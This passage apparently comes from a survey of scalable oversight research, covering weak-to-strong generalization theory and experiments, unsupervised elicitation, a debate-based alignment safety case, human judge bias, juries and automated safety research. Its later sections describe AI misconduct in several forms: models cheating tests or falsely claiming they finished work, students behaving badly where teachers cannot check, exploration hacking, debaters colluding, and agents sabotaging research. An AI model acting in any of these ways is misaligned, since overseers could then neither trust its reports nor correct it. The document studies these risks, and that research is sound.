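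Now suppose all 300 errors are sarcastic reviews that the teacher took literally. The correct rule still matches only 700 labels, but the rule "go by the literal meaning" matches all 1,000. Training favours agreement with the labels, so the student will probably learn the literal rule and misread new sarcastic reviews as its teacher did. The teacher's accuracy is 70% in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether the student will correct the teacher's errors or copy them.

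### Correction through neighbouring examples

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers one explanation of how students correct errors, which relies on students treating similar items alike. If a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases, a student that copies the wrong label will tend to get the neighbours wrong too. This adds more to its training error than ignoring the one bad label would.

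The theory measures this with a number $c$. Take any large enough group of correctly labelled items, and let $p$ be its share of all the correctly labelled ones. The group's neighbours must then include at least a share $cp$ of the wrongly labelled items. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate and $D$ the share of labels the student disagrees with. If the student always gives neighbours the same label and $D$ is not too large, then

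$$\text{student's error} \le D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, $D = 0.3$ and $c = 0.8$, the student's error is at most 0.24. The bound applies separately to each true class, such as favourable reviews. Lang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for students that give most items the same label as most of those items' neighbours.

In the sarcasm example, a paraphrase of a sarcastic review is usually sarcastic too, so its label is also wrong. This makes $c$ close to 0, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

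They tested the theory on film reviews with a very crude teacher. It labelled a review favourable if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", unfavourable if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counted words could match this teacher perfectly by counting the same two words. The actual student was a simple classifier that used SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

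| True class | Measured $c$ | Teacher's error | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on reviews without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Favourable | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors in the class with the higher $c$ and, on balance, corrected none in the other class. This fits the theory, but two classes in one data set are weak evidence. The values of $c$ are also estimates, because checking every possible group of reviews would take too long.

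Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, build on this theory and argue that students learn most from items that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. For example, a film review might call the film "incredible" and add that the writer missed their bus stop because they were thinking about it. The teacher labels the review positive using only the first remark, and the student can learn from that label that the second remark is also a sign of a positive review.

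### The misfit bound

For tasks where the models predict a number, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true values. The average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's is called the misfit. Under certain assumptions,

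$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

To see why, let $y$ be the true value, $w$ the teacher's prediction and $s$ the student's. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all items,

$$\mathbb{E}(y-w)^2 = \mathbb{E}(y-s)^2 + \mathbb{E}(s-w)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-s)(s-w)\big]$$

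Training makes the student match the teacher as closely as it can. If the student could also represent the truth, it could move its predictions slightly towards the true values, but this can't bring it any closer to the teacher. The last term therefore can't be negative, and dropping it gives the bound. Geometrically, the teacher, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees.

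The proof needs three assumptions. First, the student must be able to represent the truth. Second, the set of functions it can learn must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. The set is convex if training changes only the model's final linear layer, but usually not if it changes every layer. Third, the student must find the best possible match to the teacher over all items, not just a sample. Charikar and colleagues show that small departures from the first and third assumptions add small terms to the bound.

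Without these assumptions, disagreement alone proves little about the student's error, since a teacher's error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.10 would be compatible with a student's error anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75. When the researchers swapped the models, so that the worse one learned from the better one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. A larger student is not always the stronger one. When both models had little pre-training data, the smaller one had the better representation, so the same reversal occurred.

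In a test on predicting a property of molecules, the same student was trained on labels from eight teachers. The version with the lowest value of teacher's error minus misfit was also the most accurate. For that version, the value was 0.90 and the student's actual error was 1.07, so the assumptions held only approximately. Choosing a version this way requires true labels, because the teacher's error can't be measured without them.

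*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to classification. It measures misfit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and depends on which comes first. If a teacher gives "yes" a probability of 99% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is 1.61 with the student first and 0.64 with the teacher first. The guarantee requires training that puts the student first. The usual way of fine-tuning a model on a teacher's labels puts the teacher first, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee is also for lower cross-entropy, which doesn't always mean more correct answers.

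### Which errors the student can represent

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example in which a student corrects one part of an error and copies another. The task is to predict a number $y$ that averages 0 and has a variance of 1. The teacher sees $y$ only through noise, and its best prediction is about

$$0.6\,y + 0.49\,z$$

where $z$ is random noise, also with a variance of 1. The teacher understates every value by 40%, which contributes $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to its error, and the noise contributes $0.49^2 \approx 0.24$, for a total of 0.40. The student's main feature is $y$ itself, and none of its features captures $z$ on new items. It therefore learns to predict $0.6\,y$, with an error of 0.16. It has removed the noise but inherited the understatement.

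On new items, the misfit between student and teacher is 0.24, exactly the amount by which the student improves. On the training items it is almost zero, because the student has enough minor features to memorise the noise in each label. A developer who measured disagreement only on the training data would wrongly conclude that the student had copied everything. Xue and colleagues use this difference to criticise the neighbour theory's assumption that students correct errors by failing to fit the wrong labels.

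In general, weak labels cost the student accuracy through patterns that the teacher's main features can't express and the student's can. For $n$ items with true values $\mathbf{y}$, the average squared gap between this student's predictions and those of a copy trained on true labels is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\big\|P_s\,(I-P_w)\,\mathbf{y}\big\|^2$$

$P_w$ keeps the part of $\mathbf{y}$ that the teacher's main features can express, so $I - P_w$ leaves what the teacher misses. $P_s$ then keeps the part of that remainder that the student can express. From this formula, Xue and colleagues derived a measure that needs no true labels and closely tracked students' errors in tests with 150 small models and 52 language models. But calculating it requires the teacher's internal activations, which we can't get from a human supervisor.

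If the student can't fully represent the truth, the misfit can be misleading. It is 1 in both of the cases that Li and Cai constructed with identical teacher labels:

| | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| The student drops something the teacher had right | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| The student drops something the teacher had wrong | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Comparing several teachers' labels doesn't solve this, because it shows how their errors differ but not which errors they all share. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai used only artificial data and linear students, and they don't establish how often ranking teachers by accuracy differs from ranking them by value to the student in practice.

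### What pre-training contributes

All these theories rely on the student having better features than its teacher, and a language model gets most of its features from pre-training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model the task as finding one correct direction in a high-dimensional space. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one, and on hard enough tasks, a student that starts there makes almost no progress, even with true labels.

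Pre-training gives the student a better starting direction. If that direction is close enough to the correct one, the pull towards the correct direction outweighs the teacher's bias, and the student's error falls until the bias prevents further improvement. The proof guarantees this only for starting points within a few degrees of the correct direction, but in simulations this also happened from up to about 50 degrees away. Students that trained for too long drifted back towards the teacher's level of error.

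Yao and colleagues then tested copies of two open models saved throughout pre-training, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each copy learned from a teacher with about one billion parameters to predict which chatbot answers people preferred. Roughly the first 15 Pythia copies failed to beat the teacher. Later copies improved steadily and then levelled off.

An early copy is a poor model in general, so its failure isn't surprising. A more informative result is that students did better the more accurately a simple linear classifier could already read the right answer from their activations. This accuracy predicted success better than the students' general skill at predicting text. Yao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that other theorists have proved students can beat their teachers without pre-training in some special settings.

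### When another feature is easier to learn than the truth

If most of the correct programs in a teacher's training data contain comments, the teacher may learn to approve programs with comments, and the student may learn the same from the teacher's labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses misleading features like this, which cause errors when the mix of cases changes between training and use, for example if commented programs become more common. The student picks up less of the misleading feature if its representation of commented and uncommented programs differs from the teacher's.

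A student can also have misleading features of its own. Some weak-to-strong methods, such as the confidence loss, let the student's answers overrule the teacher's. This helps only if those answers depend on what is true rather than on a feature that is easier for the student to detect.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk in related methods, which try to get true answers from a model without true labels for the task. One such method searches the model's activations for a pattern that gives a claim and its denial opposite scores, as a pattern that tracked truth would. But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) had already proved that arbitrary features can also give opposite scores.

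In one experiment, models had to pick which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of the solutions, chosen at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

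Naturally occurring features also caused errors. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than the facts. Combining many unsupervised classifiers avoided this error but didn't reliably help on other data.

Rare cases are difficult for a different reason. A method for detecting malicious computer commands may have to learn from data that is almost entirely safe. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one (guessing would score 0.5). When at least 99% of the training data was safe, all the methods that used it scored 0.75 or less. A classifier trained instead to compare the sizes of numbers, an easier task with known answers, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter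 one.

The methods in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer. According to a summary of the paper, one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training. A teacher's labels might prevent some of these failures, for example by showing that punctuation is irrelevant, but they can't rule out a feature that also misleads the teacher. If a teacher's labels match the truth on 700 of 1,000 claims and popular belief on 900, a student that learns popular belief will fit the labels better than one that learns the truth.

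### Misbehaviour where the teacher can't check

A student may also behave worse than its teacher on cases the teacher doesn't understand. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports this in students trained towards goals that sometimes conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The students gave up some performance on one goal, in areas they knew and their teachers did not, and gained reward on the other. The problem grew as the gap in ability between student and teacher widened.

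Suppose a teacher knows the common dangerous drug combinations but not the rare ones. Its labels penalise a student that recommends a common one, but may favour a helpful-sounding answer that recommends a rare one. The student can then learn to be careful only about the combinations its teacher knows. The paper calls this deception, but a student could learn it without intending to deceive, because the labels reward it. Further tests graded by the same teacher would not reveal the problem.

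### Whether people are like weak models

Human errors are probably more like the misread sarcasm than random noise, since someone who overrates confident writing is likely to do so repeatedly. They may also be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors. If a student predicted human judgements perfectly, its misfit with human labels would be zero and the bound would not guarantee any improvement.

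Canavan and colleagues cite evidence for this concern from human supervision, where training on people's mistaken answers can make a model less accurate than it was before.

In the experiments with saved copies, students did well when the right answers were already easy to read from their activations. This also fits the suspicion that their apparent discoveries come from their pre-training text, which cannot contain the answers to questions nobody has solved.

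Burns and colleagues raised both objections to their own 2023 experiments, but still concluded that researchers could use today's models to make progress on supervising superhuman ones. In their image experiments, after all, the student had beaten its teacher without seeing any labels in pre-training.

Charikar and colleagues use an analogy to suggest how pre-training could help a student without supplying the answers. Someone who speaks Spanish and French will learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only English, even if neither has seen any Italian. Similarly, a student might combine familiar concepts to answer a new question. However, their theorem assumes that the student's concepts make the truth easy to express, which is uncertain for questions beyond human knowledge.

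The misfit bound does not depend on how the teacher makes its errors, so it applies to human teachers as well as small models. Developers could measure how often a student disagrees with its human supervisors on new items. Very little disagreement would be a warning that the student may be imitating them, though it could also mean that both are right. Developers would need some true labels to tell these cases apart, and to find out who is right when the student and supervisors disagree.

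Nobody has true labels for some uses, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method's inadequacy in such cases "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". They recommend testing methods on data with the same difficulties as the intended use, but acknowledge that real tasks may have difficulties nobody thought to include.

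## From working methods to an argument that a system is safe

A developer deciding whether to deploy a system needs more evidence than its training method's success on maths problems. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. Several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases, or similar documents, for future models.

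Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined how one might argue that a model trained by debate is safe. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. In their scenario, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman agent for its own AI research. Developers send a question to a data centre with no outside connection, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and does work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

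The argument that it won't has four main claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small during deployment.
4. In this setting, so few wrong answers can't cause a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against the agent as much as a lie.

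### Whether the agent has become good at debate

Debaters are good at debate if training has brought them close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently. To support the claim that it has, developers would need a proof that such debaters exist with realistic computing power, and evidence that training has found them. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, but the published proof for it doesn't show that training will find a good enough estimator.

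Developers can observe that the debaters' rewards have stopped rising, but this is weak evidence that the debaters are playing as well as possible, because training may be stuck. In the maths experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward levelled off early, although separate training showed that it could learn to recognise wrong answers.

Buhl and colleagues therefore want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing a strategy that would earn much more reward. They have early ideas for obtaining one but no working method, and they consider this a major gap.

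### Whether good debating means correct answers

Developers have no known correct answers to the questions that matter, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule at the end of each line of argument. This process would take far too much computation to run, but they hypothesise that its answers would mostly be right. A debate follows only one line, and good debaters should choose it by anticipating how the others would end.

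The claim then requires that debate reach nearly the same verdicts as the ideal process and that those verdicts be mostly true. Theorems support the first requirement for stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors, but Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that real research questions have such arguments.

The ideal process could also be wrong. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project will fail without being able to give step-by-step reasons, and a process built from explicit arguments would miss this. Accepting a convincing argument for a false claim would do more harm. Suppose Alice argues in one branch that a model is "robust" because it passed every test, and in another that "robust" models behave well in unfamiliar situations. Each judge sees only one branch and finds nothing wrong with it, but "robust" means something different in each. Cross-examination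 can expose such a switch, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

Systematic errors by the judges are the other weak point. Developers could measure these errors in trial debates about mathematics, though people may make different errors on questions without a checkable answer. Developers would also have to show that any model used in place of human judges imitates them accurately.

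Existing experiments can't settle how people would judge debates between superhuman models. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the main difficulty is simulating the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, and hiding a text from the judge only partly simulates it.

### Whether honesty lasts, and how many errors are tolerable

An agent that was honest in training may face different questions once deployed, or may have behaved well only because it was in training. The proposed remedy is to keep training it during deployment. Developers would use debate to evaluate every answer and action, and would regularly update the agent with the same rewards as before.

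This argument is simple, but it depends on the claims about debate. If the judge rewards a certain kind of false answer, continued training will preserve such answers. Updates also come only after the system has acted, so the remedy fails if a single action between two updates could do great harm.

The last claim is that no such action is available. Buhl and colleagues suppose that sabotage needs at least $Z$ bad actions to succeed, and that an agent with a low error rate can't take that many in one run. To be cautious, they assume that every error could be part of a deliberate plan.

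Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each of 100 runs, and is wrong 1% of the time. That makes 1,000 wrong actions in total. If they are spread evenly, each run has ten, so no run succeeds if $Z$ is 50. But if they are concentrated in 20 runs, each of those runs could have 50. Developers therefore need evidence that errors don't cluster, as well as a low average error rate.

Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from building on earlier sabotage. The finished research paper also goes through several debates with a model trained to find faults, and developers use it only if it passes all of them. However, a paper made up of true but misleading statements might still pass. Experts would have to estimate $Z$ by imagining how sabotage could work, and they may overlook a way that needs fewer steps.

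Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. It also doesn't cover settings where one mistake could be catastrophic, which probably include the uses of the most dangerous systems.

### When people give the wrong answer

Each of the three approaches ultimately depends on human judgement. People, or models imitating them, answer the last question in a debate and rate the first model in a chain of overseers. In weak-to-strong experiments, the weak teacher stands in for the people who would provide the labels. Debaters can influence human judgements without changing the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative styles of argument moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

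Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors* (2025). He separates the ideal process, in which people answer every subquestion, from the debate rules that shorten it. The more robust the argument, the more wrong answers the ideal process can tolerate. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim and a majority is enough, people can misjudge 16 of the 66 without changing the result.

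The debate rules are supposed to reach the same verdict as the ideal process with far fewer questions, so at best they are as tolerant of errors as that process. They may be less tolerant, because when a debate ends with a question about one paper, there are no other answers to outweigh a mistake.

Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may overturn the human answers to any questions he likes, up to that share. If he can overturn ten answers about the papers, Alice still has 56 of her 66 and wins. If only 55 papers support the claim, he can leave her with 45, and she loses although the claim is true. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds despite any errors within the limit.

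Bob can't list every question whose answer he would overturn, so a saved copy of him decides as each question comes up. The judge can test this copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't overturn too many answers. But the copy would have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving doesn't know whether the method still works when the debaters have limited computing power.

The share $\varepsilon$ also depends on which questions are used to measure it. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally get, but trained debaters may steer every dispute into the other 1%, so that people are wrong at the end of every debate. Developers can instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters produce, but those may be strange questions whose answers nobody can check.

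A commenter on the post raised a related objection: the questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all questions, so if Bob chooses which answers to overturn after hearing the topic, he may be able to overturn every one that matters. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without true answers. One reply suggested having teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions. Another suggested raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, which would base the limit on the system's usefulness rather than on how often people are wrong.

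Allowing for a share of wrong answers doesn't help if people disagree about what a right answer is. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues include contested values among five weaknesses of human supervision, along with bias, limited attention, limited expertise and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding value judgements from the agent's work.

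### Whether juries would help

Another way to protect the final question is to put it to several people. Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a theoretical case for this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro and colleagues summarise the argument as follows: systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce the risk. A false claim that exploits one person's bias may fail with jurors who don't share it, so the debater has to find a claim that misleads most of them.

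The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 assumes that jurors are competent and independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. If each juror is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A larger jury is therefore worse on questions that most people get wrong, and a dishonest debater will look for those questions.

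Diversity makes such questions rarer. Suppose three jurors from different backgrounds are each misled by 10% of false claims. If their weaknesses are unrelated, only 2.8% of false claims mislead at least two of them. This is a large improvement if claims arrive at random, but a debater who can search for those claims may still win every time, though the search is harder. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider this worst case crucial. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that their own jury experiments, which used fixed claims, didn't test it.

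Those experiments did support the theoretical paper's warning that a majority vote preserves an error most jurors share. Diversity also can't make up for missing expertise, since three people who can't follow a proof won't be able to check it together. Juries also take more work than a single judge, because several judges must assess every disputed question.

### Models that do not cooperate

All of these arguments assume that models try to earn the reward. Training can strengthen only behaviour that a model produces at least occasionally, so a model might deliberately avoid some behaviour to keep it from being reinforced. Researchers call this exploration hacking. An observer could mistake it for the limit of the model's ability.

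Debate assumes that each side makes its best case, so a false claim survives if the opponent withholds the objection that would refute it. Critics and chains of overseers rely on helpers to report the flaws they find, but a helper that hides a flaw looks the same as one that found none. Weak-to-strong training assumes that a student will use what it knows once the labels show it the task, but it may be impossible to distinguish a student that holds back from one that lacks the knowledge.

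Buhl and colleagues say very little is known about how serious this problem is. One test they suggest is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that neither side was overlooking or avoiding much better play.

Two copies of a model might also fail to oppose each other. Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive to collaborate that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns of, but the copies could still share a goal that outweighs winning. That would break debate's central assumption that one debater will try to expose the other's lies.

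The corresponding assumption in a chain is that no overseer sides with the model it oversees. Weak-to-strong training has no opponent, but it assumes that the teacher's errors are unintentional. If the teacher is a model, it could deliberately mislabel examples to further an aim it shares with the student.

The copies in DeepMind's maths experiments competed fiercely, and the critic attacked even correct solutions. Current training can therefore produce real opposition, though this is little evidence of how models with aims of their own would behave. The model that imitates human judges could also side with the debater. Buhl and colleagues would try to show that it can't deceive in this way, but that becomes harder as judges become more capable.

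### Supervising AI that does safety research

The agent in the debate safety case does AI research, possibly including research on whether its successor is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, including Buhl, Pfau and Irving, who helped write the safety case sketch, warn that such research could produce misleading results even without sabotage.

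They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. Safety researchers may not correct similar errors in time.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI agents' research to be harder to find than errors in human research. One reason is that training favours work that looks right to reviewers. Agents may also make mistakes a person wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They can also produce more papers than people have time to read. Current models do misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5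 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but may not be able to on harder work.

Papers that are each sound can together support a false conclusion if they share a weakness. For example, if the next agent gains an ability that several papers assumed it lacked, all of them may become wrong at once. Reviewers could base their verdict on a few key papers to make the connections easier to trace, but they would then have to trust whichever agent chose the papers.

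This is also a problem for the debate safety case, because a debate can test whether one paper contains false claims but cannot yet test how much a set of related papers proves together.

Supporters of automated safety research reply that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, checking it may remain feasible. Some also expect agents trained on a broad range of checkable tasks to become good at uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that models' success at writing is weak evidence for this, because people can judge writing fairly well. The agents that improved weak-to-strong training so quickly also had a score based on true labels.

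Other researchers think the remaining problem is smaller. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job believing that current methods will be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research funding agency, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–8%, down from an earlier estimate of 40–50%. These are expert opinions rather than tests of whether agents can judge safety evidence.

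Buhl and colleagues offer a more specific reason for hope. Early agents, used under careful conditions, might do essential safety research without any single error being disastrous. People may also be more likely to notice an error the more serious it is. That is plausible for a program that deletes files, but less so for a mistaken verdict on the next model's safety, which may look like any other research finding until the model is in use.

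Researchers can partly test who is right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the original researchers' findings. This would show how well agents judge evidence when the answer is known, but not whether they would do as well when assessing a model more capable than any before it.

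### What laboratories use

AI companies already depend heavily on AI for their research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. "Led" means the model did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of such work to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

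They also state, in October 2026, that no frontier laboratory has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. By this they mean methods such as debate, not the use of models as judges in training, which is common.

The laboratories' 2026 publications on these methods fit that statement. Google DeepMind's debate training, published in August, was an experiment on maths problems with known answers. Anthropic tried a weak-to-strong method in its production training system, but the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The closest thing to an exception is DeepSeek's use of meta-verification to train the specialised maths model it described in November 2025. Companies don't publish everything about how they train their models, so some may use such methods without saying so.

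Before adopting debate, a laboratory would have to find out whether debate works on the intended tasks. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both the critic and the judge, which requires some tasks with known answers.
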